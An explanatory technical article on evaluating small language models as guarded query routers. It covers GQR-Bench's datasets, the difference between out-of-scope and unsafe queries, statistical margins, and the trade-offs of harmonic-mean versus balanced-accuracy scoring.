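# Rejecting out-of-scope and unsafe queries with small language models: routing accuracy against rejection accuracy

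## What a small gatekeeper model decides, and the errors it can make

Guarded query routing means sending each query that reaches an AI service to the component best suited to answer it, and rejecting queries that no component should answer. Many services combine specialists: language models with different instructions, documents or tools, and sometimes a rule-based program or a human. Another model, the guarded router or gatekeeper, reads every query before any specialist does. A small language model can do this job, here meaning a generative language model that needs little enough compute to run on every query, with roughly 0.3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

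Suppose a service has three specialists, for law, finance and healthcare. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025), in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, chose the same three domains for GQR-Bench, their benchmark for the task. Four queries arrive:

| Query | Supported topic? | Safe? | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My landlord kept my deposit. Can I make him pay it back?" | Yes, law | Yes | Law specialist |
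| "How long should I roast a chicken?" | No | Yes | Reject |
| A post full of slurs against a religious group | No | No | Reject |
| "How do I word a brochure so pensioners don't notice the fund isn't real?" | Yes, finance | No | Reject |

The tenant never mentions law, but a competent model can still recognize the question as legal. The cook's question is reasonable but out of scope. The abusive post fits none of the three domains, so even a router that looks only at topic has reason to reject it. The brochure is harder to reject because a router that looks only at topic will send it to the finance specialist.

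An in-scope query is one the service exists to answer. An out-of-scope query fits no supported domain. An unsafe query carries abusive, hateful or harmful content or intent, whatever its topic. Research papers mostly use the statistical terms "in-distribution" (ID) and "out-of-distribution" (OOD), which describe whether data resemble what a model saw in training. They often count unsafe text as OOD. This shorthand is harmless for the abusive post but misleading for the brochure, which looks a lot like an ordinary finance question.

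### The formal problem and its origins

Šléher and colleagues treat routing as text classification with an exit. There are $k$ domains $D_1, \dots, D_k$, and for each new query $q$ the router returns one of $k+1$ outcomes:

$$f(q) \in \{1, 2, \dots, k, \text{reject}\}$$

In the example, $k = 3$. The developer has training data for every domain $D_i$ but none for the queries that the router should reject. This last assumption makes the problem hard. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything that isn't law, finance or healthcare, and any kind of query that the model had trained on would, almost by definition, no longer be out of distribution.

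A language model can use a description of out-of-scope queries in place of the missing examples. The prompt in the 2025 study lists Law, Finance, Health and Other, and tells the model to choose Other for any query that does not clearly belong to the first three. Some developers generate examples instead. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of a scope description and a user prompt, half on topic and half off topic. They trained small classifiers on a subset to judge whether the prompt fits the description. Such a classifier learns relevance to a stated scope, so it does not need examples of each subject it will later have to refuse.

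The reject outcome is older than today's chatbots. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) noted that neural classifiers fail without warning. A classifier trained on handwritten digits, when given random noise, still assigned its top class an average probability of 91%. But they found that this top probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, so a system can reject inputs that fall below a cut-off. They tested this on text by training a classifier on 15 of 20 newsgroup subjects. A correctly classified document from those 15 got a higher top probability than a document from the other five 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On two sets of Reuters news stories, the figures were 92% and 95%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*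 (2021) credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection".

In *DOC*, Shu, Xu and Liu (2017) studied what they and earlier researchers called open classification, and framed it as a problem with one extra class for rejection. An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax, a function that divides all the probability among the known classes and leaves no probability for "none of these". *DOC* instead gives each class its own yes-or-no output and threshold, and rejects a document if every class's score is below its threshold.

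Research on virtual assistants brought the problem closer to its present form. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) collected 22,500 short queries that match one of 150 intents (things a user may want done, such as a bank transfer) and 1,200 in a similar style that match none. BERT, the strongest classifier tested on in-scope queries, labelled about 96% of them correctly, but no system caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope ones. The dataset reserved 100 out-of-scope queries for training. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moved all 1,200 into the test set, leaving none for training, which matches the stricter assumption above. GQR-Bench then added unsafe text and unsupported languages to what a router must reject.

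### Three errors

In a false rejection, the gatekeeper refuses an in-scope query and the user is told that the service can't help. In a false acceptance, it lets an out-of-scope or unsafe query through to a specialist. In a misroute, it accepts an in-scope query but picks the wrong specialist, for example by sending a question about suing a hospital to the healthcare specialist instead of the legal one.

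Larson and colleagues regarded false acceptance as the worse error because it gives the user a completely wrong response, whereas a false rejection only produces a fallback message that invites another try or explains what the system covers. That ranking makes sense for an assistant that handles to-do lists and bank balances, but it is much less convincing for someone with a medical question. Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on GQR-Bench in *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, and they warn that over-rejection denies people legal, financial or medical help. It most affects queries that share words with sensitive material, such as a question about a safe dose of painkillers.

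They add that two of their models, Granite 4 Tiny and Mistral 7B, would block most valid requests under a plain prompt. Their figures support this for Granite 4 Tiny, which sent only 37.29% of in-scope queries to the right domain, but not for Mistral 7B, which routed 69.53% correctly. Both models rejected over 99% of the queries they should have rejected, so an operator who checked only rejection accuracy would have found nothing wrong with either.

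The harm from a false acceptance depends on the query. If the chicken question reaches the law specialist, the service wastes a call and perhaps gives a strange answer. Chua and colleagues describe a less obvious risk: a benign off-topic prompt can lead a service to give medical or legal advice that its operator never intended to offer. If the fraudulent brochure request gets through, only the finance specialist can still refuse it, and a specialist with tools may be able to do more than write text.

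Misroutes get less attention, partly because in-scope accuracy counts misroutes and false rejections equally as wrong answers. A user whose query is wrongly rejected knows that something went wrong and can rephrase, but a misrouted user may have no way to tell that the answer came from a model with the wrong instructions and documents.

An operator also has to decide what happens when the gatekeeper fails. *chATLAS* (2026) describes a deployed assistant for physicists on the ATLAS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in which every query first goes through a single language-model call. If that call fails with an error, the designers let the query continue through the normal pipeline, choosing availability over protection. This "fail open" rule seems defensible for a documentation assistant, but harder to defend where the gatekeeper is the main safeguard.

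### Why the model has to be small

Every query passes through the gatekeeper, so every user waits for it. In the 2025 study, a single query took about 63 milliseconds with Llama 3.1 8B on the researchers' own machine and 667 milliseconds with GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model called over the internet. fastText, a simple classifier built on word vectors, took 0.09 milliseconds. Šléher and colleagues attribute the GPT-4o-mini delay to the remote call, which an operator can avoid by running a small model alongside the rest of the service. In the 2026 study, seven models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters took 20 to 50 milliseconds with a plain prompt. Longer, optimised prompts raised that to 50 to 280 milliseconds, which is enough to matter in a conversation where every turn passes through the router.

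The gatekeeper can offset some of the computation it adds by rejecting queries before more demanding steps run. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who deposit protein structures in a public archive. Its filter declines sales pitches, job applications and spam before the system searches any documents.

### One model or two

An alternative to a single guarded router is to use two models: a topic classifier that picks the specialist, and a guard model that only labels text as safe or unsafe. Šléher and colleagues (2026) argue against this because each request must run through both models, the operator must set two thresholds, and errors compound when the two decisions disagree.

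The argument from delay is the weakest of these. Based on the times in the 2025 study, running Llama 3.1 8B as the router and then the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B would take about 146 milliseconds, compared with 63 for the router alone. Running them at the same time would take about 83 milliseconds, the time the slower model needs. NVIDIA's documentation page *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* gives a configuration that does this with two 8-billion-parameter models, one checking topic and the other safety. Running a fastText classifier and then the guard model would take roughly as long as the parallel pair.

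OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* keeps a relevance classifier, a safety classifier and a moderation service as separate checks. By default, OpenAI's software runs such checks while the main agent is already generating and halts if one fails, so they add almost no delay for the user. However, this uses computation on queries that the system then refuses, and an agent with tools may act before a check fails. Routing can't overlap with generation in this way, because no specialist can start until the router has chosen it. Using a single model for both routing and rejection therefore mainly saves computation, and saves less time than adding up the delays of separate models would suggest.

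A better argument against using two checks is that their wrongful refusals add up. If each check wrongly refuses 5% of in-scope queries and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly refuse 9.75%. However, an unsafe query gets through only if both checks miss it. Neither paper by Šléher and colleagues ran a classifier and a guard model together as one system, so the claim that the pair does worse overall is an inference.

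The closest measurement comes from Larson and colleagues, who compared a single classifier with an extra out-of-scope label against a two-stage design, in which one classifier decided whether a query was in scope and a second picked the intent. With the same 250 out-of-scope training queries, single-stage BERT got 96.7% of in-scope queries right and caught 59.2% of out-of-scope ones. The two-stage version reached 94.4% and 46.5%, or 96.0% and 40.4%, depending on how they balanced the training data. With a support vector machine, an older, weaker classifier, the two-stage design caught slightly more out-of-scope queries. These results are decent evidence against using a separate classifier to decide scope, but weak evidence about guard models, which have knowledge of harm that a topic classifier lacks.

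### One label for "off-topic" and "unsafe"

The four-label scheme in both GQR-Bench papers gives off-topic requests, such as the one about roast chicken, the same label as abusive ones, such as the slurs. The service therefore can't reply to them differently, count them separately, or be strict about harm while staying lenient about topic. Separate counts would be useful because a developer can learn from off-topic requests, but not from abusive ones, what users would like the service to do next.

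A shared label can also make a topic detector look like a safety detector. Chua and colleagues took harmful prompts from existing collections and paired each with a randomly chosen scope description. One of their classifiers flagged 99% of the prompts from HarmBench and 97% of those from TrustLLM as off-topic. This result is useful to a narrow service, because most harmful requests it receives will have nothing to do with its subject. But random pairing almost guarantees the mismatch that the classifier detects, so the figures don't show how often it would flag harmful requests that match the scope, such as the brochure query. The 2025 routing prompt, read literally, makes Finance the correct label for that query, because it defines Other by topic and does not include safety.

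Mixing a safety question into a topic check also causes errors. The 2025 study tested NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for such checks, with a prompt that restricts the topics to law, healthcare and finance but ends with a question about whether to block the message "due to safety violations". The chicken question violates no safety rule, and with Llama 3.1 8B this check let through every harmless general-knowledge question.

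A single model can do all of this. The router in *chATLAS* (gpt-oss-20b, somewhat above the size range used here) makes one call and chooses among several outcomes, two of which handle refusals. A "dangerous request" gets a refusal and a reminder of CERN's code of conduct, while a query that is "out of scope or unclear" gets an explanation of what the assistant covers or a request to clarify. The system logs each choice with a confidence score. With a label defined by harm, the brochure has a correct answer whatever its topic. The 2026 study tested only the four-label scheme, so it is an open question whether a fifth label would make a smaller model less accurate. Several of the study's models already had difficulty choosing one of four labels.

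## Collecting the queries to test with

To test a gatekeeper, a developer needs in-scope queries, each labeled with its correct destination, and queries that the gatekeeper should reject. Šléher and colleagues built GQR-Bench from ten public datasets, three for the supported domains and seven for rejection.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Test queries | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law StackExchange Prompts | Legal questions from a forum | 2,987 | Law |
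| Question-Answer Subject Finance Instruct | Finance questions | 2,956 | Finance |
| Lavita ChatDoctor HealthCareMagic | Patients' questions to doctors | 3,057 | Healthcare |
| HateXplain | English hate speech | 5,935 | Reject |
| Jigsaw | English toxic comments | 3,214 | Reject |
| Web Questions | General-knowledge questions | 2,032 | Reject |
| HateSpeech Slovak | Slovak hate speech | 959 | Reject |
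| OLID | English offensive language | 860 | Reject |
| dk_hate | Danish offensive language | 329 | Reject |
| Machine Learning | Machine-learning questions | 128 | Reject |

That makes 9,000 in-scope test queries and 13,457 to reject. The in-scope sources also supply 28,800 queries for training and 7,200 for validation, which is used to choose a model's settings. The reject queries are used only for testing. Five of the seven reject sets contain hateful, toxic or offensive text, and they hold 84% of the reject queries. The other 16% are harmless off-topic questions, like the one about roasting a chicken.

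### What GQR-Bench measures

The queries for each supported domain come from a single source. A patient's message to a doctor and a forum post about a lease differ in length, tone and formatting as well as subject, so a classifier trained on these sources can learn the style instead of the topic. In-scope accuracy can't reveal this shortcut because the test queries come from the same sources. Two classifiers fine-tuned on the training queries in the 2025 study routed 99.9% of in-scope queries correctly but rejected under 20% of the others. This is consistent with the shortcut but doesn't prove that the classifiers used it.

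Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *SCOPE* that rejection can depend on style. They built detectors that read a language model's internal activations and reject queries that look out of scope. They then had another language model write 500 paraphrases of supported queries from Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries sorted into 77 intents, while keeping the original intent. A detector based on statistical distance from familiar queries rejected nearly all of the paraphrases, but the same type of detector rejected only 5% of fresh in-scope text in a control test. A linear detector rejected 13% of the paraphrases. For a bank, all the rejected paraphrases would be false rejections, and a test set with one source per topic would not have revealed them.

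A prompted language model hasn't been fine-tuned on GQR-Bench's three sources, so it has less opportunity to use this shortcut, although the datasets are public and may have been in its original training data. Comparisons of in-scope accuracy on GQR-Bench may therefore favor trained classifiers over prompted models. Adding a second source for each domain would address this, because it would reveal a router that handles long letters to doctors well but fails on other healthcare queries, such as "ibuprofen with wine?"

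The queries meant to be rejected have a similar weakness. The five abusive sets consist mostly of social-media posts, which people wrote for each other rather than for an assistant. A rant about immigrants, for example, contains no request. Someone who wants to misuse an assistant is more likely to ask it to write the rant, and that request is worded as grammatically and politely as an ordinary query. Good results on the posts are therefore much better evidence that a model rejects pasted abuse than that it rejects harmful requests.

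It is also unclear how much of this text is abusive. Datasets for training abuse detectors usually include harmless posts for contrast. If GQR-Bench kept those, some of its "unsafe" text is ordinary chatter, which a router should reject only because it is off-topic. The guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged 93% of HateXplain but only 25% of OLID. The lower rate could mean that a large share of OLID is harmless or that the guard model misses milder insults.

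The test sets also don't separate language from abuse. The 2025 paper presents the Danish and Slovak sets as a test of unsupported languages, but both consist of hateful or offensive material. A router can reject a Danish post because it is hateful, because it is in Danish or because it has nothing to do with law, finance or healthcare. Separating these explanations would require harmless Danish queries, including some on supported topics, such as a legal question about a withheld deposit, but there are none. One classifier based on word counts rejected all of the Danish posts and 99.9% of the Slovak ones, but only 58% to 67% of the posts in the three English abusive sets. Presumably it rejected the foreign posts because their words were not in its vocabulary.

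GQR-Bench has no unsafe requests on supported topics, such as the request for a brochure that hides a fraud from pensioners. A router could therefore get a perfect score and still pass every such request to a specialist. The benchmark also has no legitimate questions that contain offensive language. For example, someone might quote a slur that a neighbour shouted and ask whether it was a crime. A router that rejects any text containing a slur does well on GQR-Bench but would turn this person away.

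Some items in Web Questions may also not be out of scope. A question about a country's currency could reasonably go to finance, and one about the illness that killed a politician could go to healthcare. In the 2026 study, Šléher and colleagues found that Web Questions and OLID were typically the hardest sets to reject, but they note that they can't tell from their results whether the cause is an unclear domain boundary or trouble with the answer format. Even Gemma 3 27B, their best model overall, accepted 5.5% of Web Questions, or about 112 items. It isn't known how many of those belong to a supported domain, but someone could find out in an afternoon by reading the questions that several strong models accept. Until then, small differences between good models on this set mean little.

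### Queries far from the scope and queries near it

A far-scope query differs from everything the service supports in subject, and often in style too. A near-scope query shares the subject matter or vocabulary of a supported domain, but no specialist covers it. For the law, finance and healthcare service, the chicken question is far-scope. "Which university is best for studying law?" is near-scope, and so is "How much chocolate is dangerous for a dog?" if the healthcare specialist covers only human health. None of the reject sets in GQR-Bench was chosen for its closeness to the three domains.

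The dataset that Larson and colleagues collected in 2019, now usually called CLINC150, comes closer. Its supported intents cover ten domains, from banking to small talk. Workers wrote some of its out-of-scope queries for a supported intent, but the queries turned out to match none. They wrote the rest from prompts on topics that the researchers found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. The same kind of worker wrote the in-scope and out-of-scope queries in the same way, so style does little to distinguish them. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" is in scope, and "create a contact labeled mom" is not.

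Larson and colleagues describe the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150 as often similar in topic to the supported ones. That holds for an assistant with 150 functions, but less so for a specialized one. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of the out-of-scope queries and found that four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards. CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are therefore mostly far-scope for a banking assistant. Which queries are near-scope depends on the service, so a developer can't rely on a ready-made near-scope test set.

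Zhang and colleagues made their own near-scope queries by withholding intents. They removed five of the 15 banking intents in CLINC150, each similar to some of the remaining ten, and treated queries for those five as out of scope. They did the same for credit cards, where the classifier had to recognize a question about one's credit score and reject a question about how to improve it. With five training examples per intent, RoBERTa, a pretrained text classifier, rejected 97.0% of the far-scope queries in the banking test and 78.4% of the near-scope ones. Its in-scope accuracy was 83.8% in both cases.

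Shared keywords explain only part of the difficulty. The researchers took the pairs of banking intents that RoBERTa confused most and hid the five words each pair most often shared, such as "bill" and "pay". Most of the confusions remained, some with high confidence. So a router that passes a test built on overlapping keywords may still accept near-scope queries worded differently.

Newer models show the same drop, though unevenly. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. One of their methods compares how probable a text is under the original model and under a copy fine-tuned on in-scope text. They set the threshold to catch 95% of out-of-scope text and measured how much in-scope text the method wrongly rejected. With newsgroup posts in scope and unrelated datasets out of scope, it wrongly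 rejected less than 2%. On CLINC150 it wrongly rejected 56% with the smaller model and 64% with the larger one. The in-scope text also changed between these tests, so distance from the scope may not account for the whole difference. They also tested SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant commands, with requests about music, books and films in scope and requests about weather and restaurants out of scope. There the figures were only 15% and 9%, so the method can evidently handle queries in a similar style when their meanings are far apart.

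*SCOPE* tests more levels of similarity between out-of-scope and in-scope queries. The linear detector rejected all of the text from an unrelated task and 94% of banking queries when only travel queries were in scope. When Li and colleagues put 38 of the Banking77 intents in scope and the other 39 out, it rejected 4% of the out-of-scope queries, and the best alternative detector rejected 18%. The exact size of this drop is uncertain, because the linear detector's AUROC on Banking77 is 0.96 in the paper's main comparison but 0.45 in this test. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random out-of-scope query higher than a random in-scope one, so 0.5 is chance.

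All of these results come from trained classifiers or from detectors that inspect a model's probabilities or activations. The scope description in a router's prompt may help it make fine distinctions, but these experiments don't test that. Still, the results suggest that a router with 97% rejection accuracy on GQR-Bench may do noticeably worse on questions about dogs and chocolate.

Near-scope queries are also the hardest to label. Shaheen and Mendelson used AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by section, with Business in scope and the other sections out. They then looked at the science and technology articles that their detector most confidently accepted. Many were about earnings and acquisitions, such as a report that Intel had posted higher profits. The dataset's labels made these false acceptances, but a reader might well call them business news. Larson and colleagues had a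 similar problem. When they prompted workers for out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were out of scope, so nearly a third would have been mislabeled without careful checking.

### How much 128 queries can show

If a router rejects a share $p$ of $n$ test queries, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its true rejection rate on queries of that kind is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

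In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 8B rejected 59 of the 128 machine-learning questions, or 46.1%. The margin of error is 8.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 55%. With 128 questions, the test is large enough to establish a serious weakness, but too small to rank the model against GPT-4o-mini, which rejected 58.

The formula fails when a router makes no mistakes, because it then gives a margin of zero. Eleven of the 22 models in the 2026 study rejected all 128 questions under the plain prompt. A common rule of thumb is that zero failures in $n$ trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about $3/n$, here 2.3%. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 such questions a month could let through more than 200.

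The 128 machine-learning questions also have a large influence on the overall result. They are under 1% of the 13,457 reject queries but count for a seventh of GQR-Bench's rejection accuracy, which is the plain average of the rates on the seven sets. (In the 2026 paper, Šléher and colleagues call it size-weighted, but their figures match the plain average.) Llama 3.1 8B scores 88.0% this way, but would score 95.2% if all the queries were pooled. The machine-learning questions also contribute about 87% of the sampling variance in the 88.0% figure, which has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. GPT-4o-mini is 0.15 points behind, and a single machine-learning question moves the average by 0.11 points.

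For a single rate, the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, so halving it takes four times as many:

| Test queries | Margin if the true rate is 50% | Margin if the true rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | ±8.7 points | ±3.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±1.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.4 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±1.0 point |

These numbers hold only if the queries are independent. Ten rewordings of one question provide much less information than ten different questions. The margins also cover only random sampling error within a given source. Another 5,000 posts like those in HateXplain would make the rate on HateXplain more precise but add no information about harmful requests to an assistant.

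### Building a test set for one's own service

A public benchmark is useful for a first comparison of models. Before deployment, an operator needs queries that match the service, and can collect them in roughly this order.

1. Write down what each specialist covers and settle the borderline cases. Someone has to decide whether inheritance tax belongs to law or finance, and whether healthcare includes dogs, before anyone can label a query. If two people label the same sample independently, their disagreements will show where the description is still vague.

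2. Sample real traffic, including the queries that the current system refuses. A log of accepted queries alone can't show false rejections. A new service has no traffic, but it can copy Larson and colleagues, who asked people to write questions and commands as they would put them to an assistant. They allowed each out-of-scope prompt to contribute at most four queries, which kept any one topic from dominating.

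3. Add near-scope queries. Rejected traffic is a good source, and so is the withholding method that Zhang and colleagues used. GQR-Bench allows a cruder version: an operator who supports only law and finance can remove healthcare from the prompt and treat its 3,057 test queries as ones to reject. Unlike the social-media posts, these are real requests for help. A person should read every near-scope query before it enters the test set.

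4. Write unsafe requests for each supported domain, and pair each with a legitimate request that uses much the same words. The request for a brochure that hides a fraud could go with one from a pensioner's daughter who wants to know how such brochures hide it. A router that rejects both is reacting to vocabulary, and one that accepts both is looking only at topic.

5. Test unsupported languages separately from abuse. Translations of supported, off-topic and abusive queries into the same language make it possible to see which property triggers a rejection. The operator should first decide whether to reject these queries at all, because a specialist that can answer in Slovak may have no reason to turn away a Slovak tenant.

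6. Set aside a final reject set and leave it alone until the prompt, model and threshold are fixed. The Python package for GQR-Bench encourages this by loading training data, in-scope test queries and reject test queries through separate functions. But since the benchmark has no reject queries for validation, anyone who wants to choose a threshold by its rejection accuracy has to use the test queries or find others. Šléher and colleagues compared several thresholds for one of their classifiers, WideMLP, and featured the one with the best test score, so that score is probably a little optimistic.

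The final reject set should come from different sources than the tuning data, because two random halves of the same data are too similar. Li and colleagues developed detectors for newsgroup posts using one set of out-of-scope questions, then tested them on sentences from another dataset. The linear detector rejected only 40% of the new sentences. Three distance-based detectors rejected none, although they still tended to give the new sentences higher out-of-scope scores than the newsgroup posts. If an operator changes the router because of results on the final set, that set becomes tuning data, and the next test needs a new one.

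## Scoring routing and rejection together

Testing a router on labeled queries gives two rates. In-scope accuracy, $a$, is the share of in-scope queries that the router sends to the right destination. Rejection accuracy, $b$, is the share of out-of-scope and unsafe queries that it rejects.

An in-scope query that the router rejects counts as wrong. Suppose a router accepts 900 of 1,000 in-scope queries and picks the right specialist for 880 of them. Its in-scope accuracy is 88%, even though it correctly routes about 98% of the queries it accepts. Some evaluations score the classifier and the rejection step separately, so a query can count as correctly classified even though the system rejects it. *OpenAUC* (2022), a paper on evaluating classifiers that can reject inputs, criticizes this practice because the resulting accuracy doesn't match what the whole system does.

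The most obvious way to combine the two rates is to count the share of all queries that the router handles correctly. That share depends on the mix of queries in the test set. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) explains that it can stay high for a system that classifies supported items very badly if most of the test items should be rejected. In GQR-Bench, 13,457 of the 22,457 test queries should be rejected, so a router that rejects everything would score 59.9%.

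Balanced accuracy and the GQR-Score avoid the problem by starting from the two rates instead of the pooled queries. Balanced accuracy is their arithmetic mean, and the GQR-Score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{a+b}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{GQR-Score} = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Four imaginary routers show how these behave:

| Router | In-scope accuracy | Rejection accuracy | Balanced accuracy | GQR-Score |
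|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Routes perfectly, rejects nothing | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Routes perfectly, but first rejects a random half of all queries | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Does both jobs fairly well | 85 | 95 | 90 | 89.7 |

Šléher and colleagues (2025) chose the harmonic mean because an arithmetic mean can hide poor performance on one task when performance on the other is very good. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017), which compares image classifiers on classes with and without training examples, also uses the harmonic mean, for much the same reason.

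The score of 50 that balanced accuracy gives a router that rejects everything is partly a matter of scale, so it is a less serious flaw than it looks. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) describes informedness, which for a yes-or-no classifier is a rescaled average of the two rates. The same rescaling here, $a + b - 100$, gives zero to the router that rejects everything and leaves the order of all routers unchanged. It therefore matters more whether the two means rank real routers differently.

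### A pair of models that swap places

They do for two of the weakest models in the 2026 study, under the plain prompt:

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy | 18.11 | 65.43 |
| Rejection accuracy | 99.97 | 31.17 |
| Balanced accuracy | 59.0 | 48.3 |
| GQR-Score | 30.7 | 42.2 |

Llama leads Gemma by almost 11 points on balanced accuracy but trails it by more than 11 points on the GQR-Score. Christen, Hand and Kirielle warn in *A review of the F-measure* that different measures can lead to very different choices of classifier, as they do here.

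Out of every 1,000 in-scope queries, Llama sends only 181 to the right specialist, but it accepts almost none of the queries it should reject. Gemma routes 654 out of 1,000 correctly, but accepts 688 out of every 1,000 it should reject. Because Gemma wrongly accepts more queries than it routes correctly, its balanced accuracy is slightly worse than that of a router that rejects everything. That measure suits an operator who counts both kinds of error equally. An operator who mainly wants to help users, and whose specialists can handle stray questions, might prefer Gemma, but neither model is a good choice for most operators with this prompt.

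### The exchange rate inside the harmonic mean

A combined score implies a rate at which a gain in one accuracy makes up for a loss in the other. For balanced accuracy the rate is always one to one. To find it for the GQR-Score, call the score $H$ and see how it responds to a small change in each rate:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial a} = \frac{2b(a+b) - 2ab}{(a+b)^2} = \frac{2b^2}{(a+b)^2} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial b} = \frac{2a^2}{(a+b)^2}$$

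Dividing the first by the second gives the value of one point of in-scope accuracy, measured in points of rejection accuracy:

$$\frac{\partial H / \partial a}{\partial H / \partial b} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^2$$

The rate depends on where the router already is:

| Model, plain prompt | In-scope accuracy | Rejection accuracy | Rejection points that one in-scope point is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
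| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.11 | 99.97 | 30 |
| Granite 4 Tiny | 37.29 | 99.75 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.69 | 97.37 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.43 | 31.17 | 0.23 |

These rates apply to small changes, but large changes can be just as lopsided. If a new prompt raised Granite's in-scope accuracy by ten points, to 47.29%, its rejection accuracy could fall from 99.75% to 63.7% without lowering its GQR-Score. It would then let through about 363 of every 1,000 queries it should reject, instead of two or three.

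An operator might want that exchange if nearly all the extra queries were harmless ones about roast chicken and the service existed to help people who have nowhere else to ask. It is hard to imagine anyone wanting it if the extra queries were requests for fraudulent brochures. Even the first operator would have trouble defending the whole table, because the harm an error does and the frequency of each kind of query depend on the service and its users. They don't change by a factor of more than 100 when Llama 3.2 3B replaces Gemma 3 1B.

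*A note on using the F-measure for evaluating record linkage algorithms* (2018) raises this objection against the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a system's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true positives that it finds). The F-measure is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights depend on the method under evaluation, when they should depend on the problem and the user. The same algebra applies here:

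$$H = \frac{b}{a+b}\,a + \frac{a}{a+b}\,b$$

The weight on in-scope accuracy is 0.85 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.32 for Gemma 3 1B, so comparing their GQR-Scores means comparing sums with different weights.

The changing exchange rate can be justified, though. The textbook *Information retrieval* derives a harmonic measure for document search from explicit assumptions about the user, an argument its author first published in 1974. One assumption is decreasing marginal effectiveness, which means that a user may give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall but refuse to do it again. The textbook also allows for users who value precision and recall unequally by weighting them differently. Using such a weight in the GQR-Score would multiply the exchange rate by a constant but leave the factor $(b/a)^2$ in place.

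Decreasing returns seem reasonable when one person is searching for documents, since they may need the first few much more than the last few. They are less convincing for a gatekeeper, because each query usually comes from a different person, and the thousandth tenant whose question reaches the law specialist benefits as much as the first. People may give up on the service if it refuses too many queries, but that is a reason to set a minimum in-scope accuracy, which a harmonic mean doesn't do.

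The choice of mean matters much less for good routers. The gap between the two is

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{2ab}{a+b} = \frac{(a-b)^2}{2(a+b)}$$

If both accuracies are at least 90%, the GQR-Score can't be more than 0.27 points below balanced accuracy. Gemma 3 27B gets 96.03 on balanced accuracy and 96.01 on the GQR-Score. A router with accuracies of 85% and 95% loses only 0.3 points for the imbalance, although Šléher and colleagues describe the harmonic mean as heavily penalizing imbalance. The GQR-Score is useful for screening out routers that fail badly at one of the two jobs, but an operator can't tell from it that a generally good router refuses 15% of the people it should help.

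The GQR-Score is also least stable for the routers it penalizes most. Llama 3.2 3B had almost perfect rejection in both studies, but its in-scope accuracy was 26.37% in the 2025 study and 18.11% in the 2026 study. This 8-point drop lowers the GQR-Score by 11 points, from 41.7 to 30.7, but balanced accuracy by only 4.

### Averaging over the datasets

Both scores depend on how the accuracies on the seven reject sets are combined into one rejection accuracy. GQR-Bench uses their plain average. The 2025 paper correctly labels this average "unweighted", but Šléher and colleagues call it size-weighted in the 2026 paper. Weighting by size would make each query count equally, so large sets would dominate.

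The difference is clearest for Qwen3.5 2B with a few-shot prompt. The model rejected 65.81% of Jigsaw, 59.42% of OLID, 74.76% of HateXplain, 80.85% of the Danish posts, 71.43% of the Slovak posts, 40.94% of Web Questions and 1.56% of the machine-learning questions. The unweighted average of these rates is 56.40%, the published figure. Weighting them by the number of queries raises the average to 65.75% and the GQR-Score from 70.43 to 77.3. Most of the increase comes from giving less weight to the 128 machine-learning questions, of which the model rejected two.

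Repeating the calculation for other configurations shows which published conclusions depend on the choice. Two of these configurations use DSPy, a toolkit that builds prompts from a description of the task, and GEPA, a method in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt.

| Configuration | GQR-Score, sets count equally (published) | GQR-Score, queries count equally |
|---|---|---|
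| Qwen3.5 2B, plain prompt | 90.6 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, few-shot prompt | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| Granite 4 Tiny, DSPy's basic prompt | 83.1 | 87.7 |
| Granite 4 Tiny, GEPA prompt | 81.6 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2025 study) | 91.7 | 95.4 |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 (2025 study) | 87.7 | 88.2 |

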